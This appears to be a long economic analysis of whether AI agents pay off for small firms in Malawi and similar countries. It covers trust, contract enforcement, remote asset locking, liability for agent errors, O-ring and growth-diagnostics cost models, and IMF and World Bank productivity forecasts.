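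In an earlier version of the delegation study, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2009) found that firms get more from information technology when they delegate more, which also supports the pessimistic prediction. If agents mostly help managers who already have authority, owners who make every decision themselves will benefit less. The prediction depends on whether agents assist people the owner already trusts or replace people the owner doesn't trust.

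| What to look for | Low trust speeds agents up | Low trust slows agents down |
|---|---|---|
| Which firms adopt first | Firms whose owners are often away or have few relatives to employ | Firms that already delegate to managers |
| What owners let agents do | Watch stock and cash | Draft messages that a person must approve |
| How authority changes after a year | Owners raise the agent's limits | Owners keep approving everything |
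| Effect of a local seller's promise to pay for mistakes | Small | Large |

A trial could test the last row by offering some wholesalers an agent with a promise to refund losses and others the same agent without the promise. Until then, forecasters have little reason to raise or lower their estimates because of trust. The pessimistic prediction seems more likely for the most sensitive tasks, such as paying suppliers, because one mistake can cost more than the small favours clerks do for their relatives in a year.

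### Trading without courts

Most traders in poor countries manage without courts. Marcel Fafchamps and Bart Minten (2001), in *Property Rights in a Flea Market Economy*, found that grain traders in Madagascar rarely used the law and suffered few broken contracts, partly because they avoided deals that could go wrong. They inspected goods on the spot, paid in cash and placed few advance orders. A low rate of disputes can therefore mean that firms avoid the deals an AI agent would make for them, such as ordering goods unseen.

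Repeated dealing protects traders who do take such risks. A supplier has a reason to keep a promise if:

profit expected from future business > gain from breaking the promise now

Suppliers have more reason to help when an order goes wrong if they expect future business from the firm. An AI agent could weaken this incentive by switching to whichever supplier is cheapest each week.

Online marketplaces extend the same idea to strangers by publishing ratings. In an experiment on eBay, Paul Resnick and colleagues (2006) found that buyers paid about 8 percent more for goods from an established seller than for matching goods that the same seller offered under new names. Ratings work less well if AI makes fake reviews easy to produce, and they help little if a supplier can start again under another name.

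Escrow protects a single deal. The buyer pays a third party, such as a mobile-money operator, which pays the seller once the goods arrive. This works well when the only question is whether the goods were delivered. If the two sides disagree about quality, somebody still has to decide who is right.

Mediators and arbitrators can settle disputes more cheaply than a judge. But the World Bank says businesses lack access to commercial mediation in more than 40 percent of the economies in its latest B-READY report. Malawi's commercial court requires mediation by a judge before trial. Malawi also joined the main treaty on enforcing foreign arbitration awards in 2021 and has been setting up its own arbitration centre, Maravi Express reports. Arbitration could help a mining company but is unlikely to help a shop with a complaint about a $20 subscription. The ICC, an international business organisation,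 is developing an online service for small firms that it expects to cost a fraction of going to court. The ICC has no results to report yet, and it has a stake in the idea because it already runs an arbitration court.

### Locking devices from a distance

A lender can also enforce a debt by remotely locking the asset, so that the borrower can't use it until the next payment. The lock itself recovers nothing for the lender. With ordinary collateral, an unpaid lender takes the asset and sells it, but this rarely happens in rural Uganda because finding and collecting a small solar kit can cost more than the kit is worth.

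In *Digital Collateral*, Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2021) tested this with Fenix International, then Uganda's largest seller of home solar systems. The company invited 27,081 customers who had paid off their systems to ask about a loan for school fees, and 3,300 replied. The loan of 300,000 Ugandan shillings ($81) required a deposit of 50,000 shillings and 100 daily payments of 3,000.

The researchers randomly divided the customers who replied into four groups. They offered one group a loan under which Fenix would lock the solar system after a missed payment, and another the same loan without the lock. They offered a third group the loan with the lock but told those who accepted that the lock wouldn't apply after all. The fourth received no offer.

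| Result | With lock | Without lock |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who took the loan | 44% | 51% |
| Share of the loan repaid by day 150 | 70% | 57% |
| Loans fully repaid by day 200 | 66% | 47% |
| Lender's monthly return | −3.7% | −6.9% |

The third group helps show why the lock worked. Its members had accepted the threat of a lock but were never subject to it, so they differed from the first group only in their incentive to pay, and from the second only in having been willing to accept a lock. About two-thirds of the improvement in repayment came from the incentive and one-third from discouraging people who were less likely to repay from borrowing, although the second effect could have been due to chance.

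The lock raised the lender's yearly return by 38 percentage points in the working paper and by 49 in the published version (Gertler and colleagues, 2024), but the loans with the lock still lost money. Fenix had relaxed its usual rules for the trial. Its earlier loans, which also used the lock but went only to better payers, had returned 5.1 percent a month, so a lender still has to choose borrowers carefully.

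The median interest rate was 92 percent a year, and the median household with a lock had no solar power for 50 of the first 200 days. But the loan offers raised school enrolment from 88 to 91 percent in a typical family with three children, and increased spending on school by about a quarter. The researchers found no significant harm to households' finances.

The trial is good evidence that remote locking improves repayment among people who have already paid off one loan, but it is also a reason for caution about the wholesaler's payment reminders. Gertler and colleagues report that every borrower received text reminders before, on and after each due date, yet fewer than half of the loans without a lock were fully repaid by day 200. A better-worded message from an AI agent might do more, but reminders probably work best when missing a payment has a consequence.

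A wholesaler that sells sugar on credit can't disable the sugar if a shopkeeper doesn't pay, but it can stop further deliveries. The seller of an AI agent has more leverage because it can switch off the agent as soon as a monthly payment fails. Locking smartphones remotely in the same way could help the wholesaler buy another phone on credit, but it would risk losing the use of the phone, and the agent with it, in any month when cash is short.

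### Who is bound by an agent's promise

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it, but in most legal systems its promises probably bind the firm that uses it. Malawi's Electronic Transactions and Cyber Security Act of 2016 recognises contracts made by electronic message. The United Nations' 1996 model law on electronic commerce, which many countries have followed, attributes a message sent by an automated system to the person who programmed it. A Malawian court would probably attribute an agent's order to the firm in the same way.

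Uganda's Electronic Transactions Act of 2011 allows an "electronic agent" to form a contract. Like a similar South African law, it generally binds the user even if no person reviewed what the software did. It also protects people who make a serious mistake while dealing with someone else's software and have no chance to correct it. A shopkeeper who typed 100 bags instead of 10, for example, might not be bound by the order if the wholesaler's agent never asked for confirmation.

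These laws predate agents that choose their own steps, but courts elsewhere have ruled on software errors. In 2020 Singapore's highest court upheld automated currency trades at about 250 times the market price, because the winning side's programmer hadn't known that the other side would be mistaken. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. Judges in Malawi, which inherited English common law, can consider such rulings but don't have to follow them.

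A 2024 United Nations model law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it. But the other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. The model law has legal force only in countries that adopt it. The World Bank advises governments to start by checking how their existing laws apply to AI, and warns that rules give little protection without the capacity to enforce them.

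Limits on an agent's authority are fully effective only if the people it deals with know about them. When a firm lets an employee appear to have authority, the common law generally holds the firm to the employee's deals, even if the owner had privately forbidden them. A court could easily extend this rule to software agents. An owner who sets a K200,000 limit on an agent's orders should therefore tell suppliers in writing.

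### When the agent orders the wrong soap

Suppose the wholesaler's agent orders bath soap instead of laundry soap from a supplier in Blantyre. The firm has paid K2 million in advance, slightly more than a month's payroll. The supplier sends what the agent ordered and refuses a refund. The owner could sell the bath soap for K1.5 million, a loss of K500,000. These figures are assumptions.

The wholesaler would probably lose in court, because the agent's order counts as the wholesaler's own and the supplier had no reason to suspect a mistake. The wholesaler would have a much better case if the agent's log showed an order for laundry soap. But even then, a K2 million refund after 522 days would be worth K1.37 million today at 30 percent interest, less than the soap would sell for now. If the wholesaler instead sold the soap and sued for the K500,000 difference, legal costs and delay would use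 up the whole award.

A claim against the agent's seller is no better. The $100 loss, converted at the black-market exchange rate, is within the usual limit on liability, but sellers' standard terms often exclude liability for an agent's mistakes, and a lawyer abroad would cost far more than the loss. The owner should still ask the seller for a credit, since asking is free.

The wholesaler's best hope is a deal with the supplier. Suppose the supplier earns 5 percent, or K200,000, on the K4 million of goods the wholesaler buys from it each month, and taking back the soap would cost it K300,000. The supplier should then agree if refusing would lose it more than a month and a half of the wholesaler's business. The wholesaler's threat to leave is believable only if it has another supplier to go to.

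Preventing the mistake would have been much cheaper. If the owner's time is worth twice a clerk's, checking an order for five minutes costs about K220. If there is a 2 percent chance of an error and the check would catch it, checking is worthwhile whenever a mistake could cost more than K11,000. The owner might set limits like these.

| Action | What the agent may do alone |
|---|---|
| Quote list prices and confirm stock | Everything |
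| Reorder a usual item from a usual supplier | Orders up to K200,000, if the supplier accepts returns |
| Order a new item or use a new supplier | Prepare the order for the owner |
| Give credit, change payment terms or settle a dispute | Nothing without the owner's approval |

The owner could also pay suppliers half the price with the order and half after the stock-keeper has checked the delivery. In the soap dispute, the wholesaler would still have K1 million, and the supplier would have to choose between taking back the soap and going to court itself. Suppliers know this, so a new one may insist on full payment in advance.

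## Finding which precondition binds

Whether poor conditions make an AI agent expensive or useless depends on how the preconditions combine. The wholesaler in Lilongwe can buy a battery for power cuts, count its stock more often and limit what the agent may order, and a forecaster can add up the cost of these fixes. But if the stock-keeper enters false counts, the agent will sell goods that aren't there, however good the battery is.

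### Costs that add up and requirements that multiply

In the simpler case, a firm can solve every problem by spending money. The agent is worth having if its benefits exceed the subscription plus the cost of backup power, data, security and upkeep. A slightly less reliable power grid makes the agent slightly more expensive, and a cheaper subscription can offset that.

Savings elsewhere don't help if one missing part stops the whole thing from working. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled production as a series of tasks in which a mistake in any one can ruin the product. The theory takes its name from the part that failed in the space shuttle Challenger. Leaving out capital, the model is:

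expected output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × n × B

Here n is the number of tasks, B is output per worker when nobody makes a mistake, and each q is the share of the product's value that survives one task. Quantity can't replace quality, so a restaurant can't make up for a bad chef by hiring a second bad one. Small differences in q compound across tasks. With ten tasks, a firm whose workers have a q of 0.99 keeps 90 percent of the product's value, while one whose workers have a q of 0.9 keeps 35 percent.

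Suppose an AI agent needs power, a connection and correct records, and has each of them 90 percent of the time. If they fail independently, it has all three together only 73 percent of the time:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently, but infrastructure often fails together, since a long blackout can shut down both the office and the phone mast. The agent would work 90 percent of the time if the three always failed at the same moment, and 70 percent if their failures never overlapped.

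Kremer also shows that when tasks follow one another, the most reliable workers should do the last ones, because a late mistake wastes all the work before it. The wholesaler's owner should therefore check an order just before the firm pays or the truck leaves.

The same logic can make adoption sudden. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) finds that automating one task changes the value of automating the others, so firms may have to adopt in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) adds that both the order of tasks and the share that AI can do matter. The wholesaler's agent saves much less time if it has to wait for a clerk to check the paper stock book between taking an order and writing the invoice than if it does all three steps in a row. Use among such firms could stay low for years and then jump once they put their stock records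 online.

Many preconditions become a cost rather than a requirement when someone sells a substitute. A battery pack can meet the need for power for about K18,000 a month, but it is harder to buy a substitute for an honest stock count.

### Tests for a binding constraint

Governments face a similar problem when they have dozens of possible reforms and can manage only a few. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, advise them to start with the constraint whose easing would do most good. In their framework:

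gain from easing a constraint = direct effect + effects through all the other constraints

A constraint's shadow price is the direct effect of easing it slightly. The other effects can be negative. For example, cheaper imported parts might draw more resources into an industry that tariffs have already made too large. Since nobody can work out all these effects in advance, Hausmann and colleagues recommend choosing the constraint with the largest direct effect and hoping that this effect outweighs the rest. That constraint may not be the one that looks worst. Rodrik (2013) points out in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics* that a poor country could have a huge tax on aircraft making, but abolishing it would hardly matter.

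In this method, an analyst works down a tree of questions, starting with whether investment is low because finance is expensive or because returns are low. If returns are low, the cause might be poor infrastructure or skills, or investors might expect taxes, corruption or crime to take the profits.

Brazil and El Salvador show how prices help to identify which precondition binds. Both had low savings and little schooling around 2000, and both grew slowly. But Brazil had paid real overnight interest rates of over 30 percent to attract savings, and its educated workers earned some of the highest returns to schooling in Latin America. El Salvador had low interest rates, and its banks were lending their spare money in neighbouring countries. When Salvadorans abroad sent more money home, investment didn't rise. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that a lack of savings held back Brazil but not El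 Salvador.

*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) developed the approach further, and *Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (Lippolis, 2022) lists its four tests. The table applies them to two preconditions that might bind in Malawi.

| Test | If power binds | If dollars bind |
|---|---|---|
| The shadow price is high | Firms pay far more than the grid price for backup | Firms pay K5,000 for a dollar that costs K1,751 at the banks |
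| Easing the constraint changes the outcome | Firms use agents more in months with few cuts | Subscriptions rise when banks have dollars to sell |
| People try to get round it | Residents climb hills to charge their phones | Owners pay with a relative's card abroad |
| Those who need little of it do better | Phone-based agents spread faster than office ones | Exporters and charities with dollar income adopt first |

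The dollar prices and the trips to charge phones are facts, but most of the other entries are predictions that a survey could check. Judging by price alone, dollar cost is a strong candidate for the binding precondition.

The price test fails when both supply and demand are missing, as Aghion and Durlauf pointed out in 2009. If a town has neither steady power nor firms with computers, nobody there will pay much for backup power, and power will look unimportant even though any future AI agent would need it. Regulated prices also make the test less reliable. In *Is Electricity Supply a Binding Constraint to Economic Growth in Developing Countries?*, McCulloch and Zileviciute (2017) reviewed 55 growth diagnostics and found that over 40 percent listed electricity as a binding constraint, but that high electricity prices weren't a reliable sign of one.

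Other critics doubt that the method gives a single answer. Felipe and Usui argue that the branches of the tree aren't independent, and Habermann and Padrutt argue that the result depends heavily on how the analyst applies the method. *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, by Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues including Hausmann himself, acknowledges that a shortage of finance is often hard to rule out. Rodrik accepts that nobody can be sure of having found the right constraint, but replies that the method still forces people who recommend a reform to say which problem they think it solves and what evidence they have. This defence is modest but good, and it applies equally to someone who forecasts that better electricity will bring AI agents to Malawi.

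### Which preconditions stop which agents

The marks below are judgements about typical agents in a low-income country. "Rules out" means most users would do better without the agent until the problem eases.

| Problem | Agent reached by phone | Agent in a firm's software | Agent on local equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wages | Barely matters | Rules out | Rules out |
| Power cuts | Barely matters | Adds cost | Adds cost |
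| No grid at all | Barely matters | Adds cost | Rules out |
| Poor connection | Adds cost | Adds cost | Barely matters |
| Users without phones | Rules out | Adds cost | Barely matters |
| Theft and fraud | Barely matters | Adds cost | Adds cost |
| Poor records and upkeep | Barely matters | Rules out | Rules out |
| Weak courts | Barely matters | Adds cost | Adds cost |

The entries for low wages are based on the assumption that agents in software and on equipment only save staff time, while phone agents mostly give advice that users couldn't otherwise get. The low-wage mark wouldn't apply to a clinic's scanner that does a missing specialist's job, but the scanner would still need power and repairs.

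A country's average score across these problems would be a poor guide to adoption, because better courts wouldn't help a farmer without a phone, and the wholesaler's stock book would still be wrong if more people had phones.

### The wholesaler's full cost

The next table lists the wholesaler's monthly costs for 300 tasks, using the black-market exchange rate and an assumed cost of K35,000 per error.

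| Monthly cost | Kwacha |
|---|---|
| Subscription | 100,000 |
| Errors, at an added chance of 2 percent | 210,000 |
| Checking, 15 minutes a task | 99,150 |
| Upkeep | 58,400 |
| Power, with a battery pack | 18,000 |
| Data | 6,500 |
| Fraud, with spending limits | 1,700 |
| Agent, total | 493,750 |
| Clerks alone | 396,600 |

The agent costs about K97,000 more a month than the clerks. In the table below, one condition changes at a time while the others stay fixed.

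| Change | Agent's cost minus clerks' cost, kwacha a month |
|---|---|
| None | 97,000 |
| No fraud | 95,000 |
| Free data | 91,000 |
| A grid that never fails | 83,000 |
| Free upkeep | 39,000 |
| Checking takes 5 minutes | 31,000 |
| Dollars at the official rate | 7,000 |
| The subscription becomes 13 times cheaper | 5,000 |
| The agent's warnings prevent one K100,000 bad debt a month | −3,000 |
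| Half as many errors | −8,000 |
| Clerks' pay rises by half | −43,000 |

A perfect grid would close only a seventh of the gap. Halving the errors or raising pay substantially would reverse the decision, and a large price cut or access to official dollars would almost reverse it. On these numbers, errors are the most useful constraint to ease, and a better agent or better records at the firm could ease it.

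Partial improvements can also work in combination. Cutting errors by a quarter would save K52,500, and halving the subscription would save K50,000. Neither saving alone would make the agent cheaper than the clerks, but the two together would. Rodriguez made a similar point against growth diagnostics in 2005, asking why a government should remove one constraint completely when it could halve two.

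Record-keeping can still be like one of Kremer's tasks. If a careless stock count raised the added chance of an error to 4 percent, errors would cost K420,000 a month, which is more than the clerks cost. The agent would then be a bad purchase even if the subscription, power and everything else were free.

### The same firm in Kenya

The Kenyan column shows the same firm in Nairobi, with each clerk paid an assumed $300 a month. It also uses a higher cost per error, $20, and an assumed $30 for each of a technician's four visits a year. The hours are the same in both cities.

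| Dollars a month | Lilongwe | Nairobi |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | 20 | 20 |
| Errors | 42 | 120 |
| Checking | 20 | 108 |
| Upkeep | 12 | 33 |
| Power, data and fraud | 5 | 9 |
| Agent, total | 99 | 290 |
| Clerks alone | 79 | 433 |

In Nairobi the agent saves $143 a month, and few single changes would reverse that. Replacing the battery pack with a petrol generator at Malawian prices would add about $25 to the monthly cost. The saving would disappear if the added chance of an error rose from 2 to about 4.4 percent, or if the clerks' pay fell to about $160 a month. If the Nairobi firm paid Lilongwe wages, converted at the black-market rate, it would do better without the agent.

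The result depends mainly on the assumed pay. The Kenyan clerk earns 1.9 times as much as the Malawian one at the official exchange rate and 5.5 times as much at the black-market rate. That range is plausible, since *We don't know why Malawi is poor* (Mousa, 2026) puts Kenya's GDP per person at just over three and a half times Malawi's.

As in Lilongwe, the saving also depends on the staff hours that the agent frees. The Nairobi firm loses money too unless its owner can use or stop paying for at least 126 of the 225 hours freed each month. Few firms in the World Bank's six-country survey, which included Kenya, used agents or process automation, so a calculated saving evidently doesn't persuade most owners. Where the wage calculation favours the agent, a forecaster should look next at records, trust and whether owners know such products exist.

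### Will useful agents bring their own complements?

Deena Mousa, who makes grants and writes about AI and development, disputes the optimistic view that these obstacles are temporary because somebody will profit from supplying the electricity, phones and skills that agents need if agents become valuable enough. She points out that electricity has been useful for 140 years, yet about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa still don't have it. She also argues that there are usually several bottlenecks at once, so fixing one of them yields too little to attract investors.

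Kremer's arithmetic supports the point about bottlenecks. If power and connections each work 50 percent of the time and records are right 90 percent of the time, an agent works 22.5 percent of the time. Raising power to 90 percent adds 18 percentage points, and then raising connections to 90 percent adds another 32. Much of the return on the second investment depends on the first, but the first investor may not receive any of it.

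More than nine in ten people worldwide now have electricity, so its usefulness did attract investment in most places, although slowly. McCulloch and Zileviciute also note that the economies of Ethiopia, Tanzania and Mozambique were growing fast when few people there had electricity, and that power shortages can result from growth as well as hold it back.

Mobile phones are the best counterexample. Phone companies could afford to power their own masts and recruit sellers because each controlled several of the missing preconditions and earned money from every call. For the same reason, a mobile-money operator selling AI agents might find it worthwhile to finance phones and train shopkeepers.

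Demand for agents wouldn't justify rebuilding the grid. The wholesaler's equipment uses about K4,100 of electricity a month. Ten thousand such firms would bring the utility K41 million a month, or about $8,200 at the black-market rate, which would cover little of the cost of a power station. Agents are therefore likely to attract investment in complements that are cheap and easy to charge for, such as batteries, phones and local support. Turbines, courts and foreign reserves will depend on much larger forces than the demand for agents.

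### Malawi's politics

In an essay on Malawi, Mousa asks why the country stayed poor when the usual explanations don't apply. In 1994, just after the genocide, Rwanda's GDP per person was $575 and Malawi's was $976. Thirty years later, Rwanda's was $3,265 and Malawi's was $1,634. Over that time Malawi had no war or insurgency and held regular elections, and in 2023 it received about two and a half times the global average aid per person. Mousa argues that low farm yields, little manufacturing and bad infrastructure mostly describe Malawi's poverty rather than explain it.

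Farming technology had already improved a great deal without transforming countries like Malawi. Mousa infers that technology isn't the binding constraint there, and that the arrangement that absorbed those earlier gains may also absorb gains from AI. She has since described the constraints in most poor countries as political and structural rather than informational.

Others who know Malawi well give similar accounts. Archibald (2026), in *Could cash succeed where maize has failed in Malawi?*, blames elite politics for sustaining a corrupt maize economy that keeps small farmers poor. The World Bank says that growth requires aligning political incentives with development goals. But its eleven case studies of recent successes in Malawi, including public-sector reforms, suggest that committed leaders and good management can achieve something within the existing system.

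The comparison with Rwanda is weaker than it looks, because 1994 was an abnormally bad year there and some of the later growth was recovery. One reply to Mousa pointed to the economic policies of Malawi, which ranks 147th of 165 countries for economic freedom. That is compatible with a political explanation, since politicians choose the policies. Another reader complained, fairly, that the essay barely considers what AI might make possible. AI that could do most of an agronomist's or accountant's work would be a bigger change than better seed.

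A political obstacle to growth doesn't necessarily stop a firm from buying an agent, but in Malawi the shortage of dollars connects the two. Anyone who can buy $1,000 at the official rate and sell it on the black market makes about K3.2 million, nearly a year of a clerk's pay. People with that access have a strong reason to oppose a single market rate. The government may have other reasons for keeping the official rate, such as fear of higher prices for fuel and medicine. The wholesaler pays almost three times what its subscription would cost at the official rate, and a better AI model wouldn't remove that extra cost.

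### Which constraints AI could ease

Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) examines the reverse question of which obstacles to development AI might remove. The essay gives its most optimistic assessment to the burdens of geography, such as tropical disease, heat and poor soils. AI could help with problems that are largely due to missing knowledge, by speeding up the search for drugs against neglected diseases, helping health workers make diagnoses and improving weather forecasts for farmers.

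Its outlook for institutions is less hopeful. AI can help a competent tax office find fraud, but it can also make surveillance cheap for a government that would rather suppress complaints than provide services. If machines replace workers, rulers may also have less reason to educate or listen to them. If rich countries automate their factories, poor countries could lose the low-wage manufacturing that lifted much of East Asia out of poverty.

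Rethink Priorities concludes that the optimistic case holds only if geography is the main constraint, AI does not make institutions much worse, and manufacturing stays open to poor countries or is replaced by something as good. The warning about surveillance is plausible, but it is uncertain how often the harm would outweigh the benefits of better services. One reply to Mousa offers a more hopeful view of trade, in which automating office work raises demand for manual labour and poor countries export more of what their workers make.

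The essay's distinction between missing knowledge and missing infrastructure or political will is useful for understanding adoption. AI can already help the wholesaler with missing knowledge by copying its stock book and flagging customers who are likely to pay late, but it can't supply the firm with dollars.

The AI boom might do so indirectly, by raising demand for minerals. The World Bank sees Malawi's recent mineral discoveries as a chance to earn foreign exchange, but Rethink Priorities warns that mining money can entrench the elites who control it. If most of the new dollars went to people with political connections, the wholesaler could still have to pay the black-market rate.

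## Adjusting a global forecast

A forecast of capability, such as when an AI agent will be able to keep a small firm's accounts, needs little correction for Malawi, because power cuts in Lilongwe don't slow the research that makes agents better. Forecasts of use, such as the share of firms with an agent in 2035, need a large correction. So do forecasts of economic effects, such as how much agents will add to output, because those effects depend heavily on use.

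A capability forecast still needs to be checked against local languages and record-keeping. Developers mostly test agents in English and on digital records, so an agent that passes those tests may do worse with Chichewa messages and a handwritten stock book.

### From adoption to output

Many projections of AI's economic effect follow Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and multiply three numbers:

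productivity gain = exposure × adoption × saving per task

Adoption here means the share of exposed work, or work that AI could affect, for which firms use AI. Acemoglu estimated that about 20 percent of work in the United States is exposed, that firms would find AI profitable for 23 percent of that work within ten years, and that AI would cut costs by 14.4 percent where they used it. These estimates imply that total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used, would rise by only about 0.66 percent in a decade.

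Acemoglu's estimate is probably too low, because its inputs came from early studies of AI and its method leaves out new products and faster scientific research. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated a gain of up to 6 percent using more optimistic assumptions. The World Bank also cites an estimate that AI had raised American labour productivity 2.2 percent above its January 2020 forecast by 2026. Other events since January 2020 may explain part of that gain, and labour productivity is a different measure from the one Acemoglu used, but even half of the gain would be more than he expected in ten years.

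The formula is more reliable for comparing countries, because an error in the saving per task cancels out if it is similar across them. The World Bank applied it to 52 countries and found that the expected gains in advanced economies were more than double those in emerging and developing ones. Lower adoption accounted for two-thirds of the difference and lower exposure for one-third.

With a product, the natural way to make such a split is to compare logarithms. If the whole gap were 2.5-fold, for example, a two-thirds share would mean a 1.8-fold gap in adoption and a 1.4-fold gap in exposure, since 1.8 × 1.4 is about 2.5. Low-income countries are further behind on adoption. Exposure is about three times as high in high-income countries, and AI use among internet users is 36 times as high, so adoption's share of the gap is:

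log 36 ÷ log (36 × 3) = 77 percent

The share rises to 81 percent when the calculation uses the roughly 100-fold gap in use across the whole population. A forecaster who wants to know whether Malawi will keep up should therefore focus mostly on adoption.

The split makes adoption and exposure look more independent than they are. A farmer whose work AI can barely help has little reason to adopt it, so some of the gap in adoption comes from the gap in exposure. The split also holds only if AI saves the same share of costs everywhere. For the wholesaler in Lilongwe, the agent costs more than the clerks, so adopting it would lower the firm's productivity.

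### The IMF's estimate for sub-Saharan Africa

Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Potential*, applied the same formula to sub-Saharan Africa for the IMF. They estimated exposure, adoption and savings for each sector and weighted the sectors by their size. Under current conditions, AI would raise the region's productivity by 0.2 percent over ten years, compared with about 1 percent in Europe and the Western Hemisphere. They then added more optimistic assumptions one at a time.

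| Assumption | Productivity gain over ten years, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Current conditions | 0.2 |
| AI becomes useful in more sectors | +0.3 |
| Faster adoption | +0.8 |
| AI makes farming more productive | +0.8 |
| All of the above | 2.1 |

Higher productivity also attracts investment, which raises output further:

output gain = productivity gain ÷ (1 − capital's share of income)

With capital earning a little under half of income, output rises by 0.4 percent under current conditions and 4.0 percent on the faster path. In allAfrica's *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026), three of the researchers compared 0.2 percent with about 4 percent and described both as gains in GDP. The 0.2 percent is a productivity gain, so the faster path raises output about ten times as much as the slower one, not twenty.

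Faster adoption alone would bring only a small part of the 4 percent. A chart in the IMF paper puts low adoption at 16 percent and high adoption at 30 percent. Moving from low to high with nothing else changed would raise the productivity gain from 0.2 to less than 0.4 percent. The 0.8 points in the table seem to require both adoption of about 40 percent, a rate the paper uses elsewhere, and AI that is already useful in more sectors.

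The farming estimate is plausible but uncertain. In one study that Schindler and colleagues cite, farmers who received AI advice by text message had 16.6 percent higher yields than similar farmers who didn't. The study covered only one season, and because it didn't assign the advice at random, the farmers who signed up may have been more ambitious to begin with. The assumption about investment matters even more, since it accounts for 1.9 of the 4.0 percent. Investment is unlikely to respond so strongly where firms borrow at 30 percent interest.

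Schindler and colleagues also mention that effects spreading between sectors, such as workers having to change jobs, could reduce the gain by about 0.1 percentage points a year, which they call limited. Over a decade, this adds up to about 1 percent of output, a quarter of the gain on the faster path and more than the whole gain on the slower one.

The low estimate reflects current conditions and the high one depends on policy, so neither is a forecast. A forecaster who gave the high estimate a 20 percent chance and the low one an 80 percent chance would expect an average gain of 1.1 percent across the region. Malawi's gain would probably be smaller, because the regional average gives most weight to the largest economies. Under current conditions, South Africa's productivity would rise by about 0.4 percent, the highest estimate in the region, while several countries with low exposure would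 gain almost nothing.

The African Development Bank's headline figure looks far higher. According to WeeTracker's *AI Boom On Track To Supply USD 1 T GDP Boost* (2025), the bank estimates that AI could add $1 trillion to Africa's economy by 2035, nearly a third of the continent's current annual output. Anyone using such a figure needs to know whether it is the gain in one year or the total over many. If Africa otherwise grew by 4 percent a year, a gain of $1 trillion in 2035 alone would be about 22 percent of that year's output, which is far more optimistic than the IMF's faster path. A total of $1 trillion over the ten years would be about 3 percent of everything Africa produced in that time, which is roughly in line with the IMF's path.

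### The World Bank's scenarios

In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises the growth rate that emerging and developing economies can sustain in the 2020s from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year. For advanced economies, the rate rises from 1.2 percent to between 1.3 and 3.6 percent. After ten years at the highest rates, output would be about 8 percent larger than otherwise in emerging and developing economies and 26 percent larger in advanced economies.

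These figures fall far short of the claim in an August press release from the World Bank (2026) that, with AI, developing countries could make a century's progress in ten years if their governments acted quickly. At 4.9 percent growth instead of 4.1, their economies would grow as much in ten years as they otherwise would in about twelve. The claim may hold for particular services, such as medical advice where there are few doctors, but not for incomes. The growth figures are also a poor guide to Malawi, because China and India make up much of the developing group's output.

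The World Bank separately models how exposure and adoption could change by 2035 in low- and middle-income countries. If AI progresses moderately, a quarter of jobs there become exposed. In a more advanced case, where AI learns to do routine manual work, three-quarters of occupations become exposed. More than half of workers hold such jobs, about four times the current share. Adoption could grow even more than exposure, rising more than tenfold by 2035 if AI spreads much as the internet did, and nearly twentyfold if poorer countries are on course to catch up completely by 2055. The bank concludes that the pace of adoption matters more than technical progress, but considers complete catch-up unlikely. In its baseline, the gap in adoption between rich and poorer countries widens from 24 to 46 percentage points.

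The manual-work case is especially important for Malawi, where most people work in agriculture. Software can't weed a field, so adoption would require machines that are expensive, easy to steal and hard to repair. Suppose that AI can now help with 10 percent of a country's work and firms use it for a tenth of that, or 1 percent of all work. If robots then allow AI to help with another 50 percent of work, but employers use them for only a hundredth of that, total use rises to 1.5 percent. Use would grow by only half, even though the share of work AI could help with had grown sixfold.

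### Why other forecasts are much faster

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) suggests that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, offers 20 percent annual growth in the developing world as a dream scenario. Ten years of that growth would make an economy six times its starting size, while the IMF's faster path would make it 4 percent larger than it would otherwise have been.

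Even Amodei expects economic development to need deliberate effort, and he is less confident about it than about medicine. He also worries that people who make bad decisions may refuse the tools that would help them, and so fall further behind. But the AI adviser in Kenya harmed struggling businesses, so some people who refuse such a tool may be choosing sensibly.

The fast and slow views differ mainly in what they assume about automation. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, 2019) models the economy as a set of tasks, with automation raising the share that machines perform. If machines take over nearly all tasks, including building more machines, growth speeds up. In Acemoglu's calculation, AI makes only a limited set of tasks cheaper, and output settles at a slightly higher level.

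This choice determines how much a delay costs. Suppose AI gradually adds B to yearly growth in rich countries, and a poor country gets the same boost D years later. Once both have the full boost, the poor country's income compared with what it would have had without the delay is:

income with delay ÷ income without delay = e^(−B × D)

| Full boost to yearly growth | Income lost with a 5-year delay | Income lost with a 10-year delay |
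|---|---|---|
| 0.4 percentage points, similar to the IMF's faster path | 2% | 4% |
| 2.4 points, the World Bank's highest case for advanced economies | 11% | 21% |
| 10 points, near-complete automation (assumed) | 39% | 63% |

Two forecasters could agree that Malawi will be ten years behind in adopting AI agents and still disagree about whether the delay is a minor loss or a disaster. To resolve this, they would need to know how much of the world's work, including physical work, AI will automate, and they can't learn that from data on Malawi.

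The delay also depends on the kind of automation. If a machine's cost relative to wages is the only obstacle, the delay is roughly:

delay = years for the machine's cost to halve × log₂(how many times higher wages are in the rich country)

An American clerk earns about 32 times as much as one in Lilongwe at the official exchange rate, so a machine that costs the same as the American would have to halve in cost five times to match the clerk in Lilongwe. Assuming the cost of robots halves every three years, that would take them 15 years. For AI software, it would take less than a year and a half if prices fell at the fastest rate seen so far. The most optimistic growth forecasts depend on robots, which would therefore reach Malawi last.

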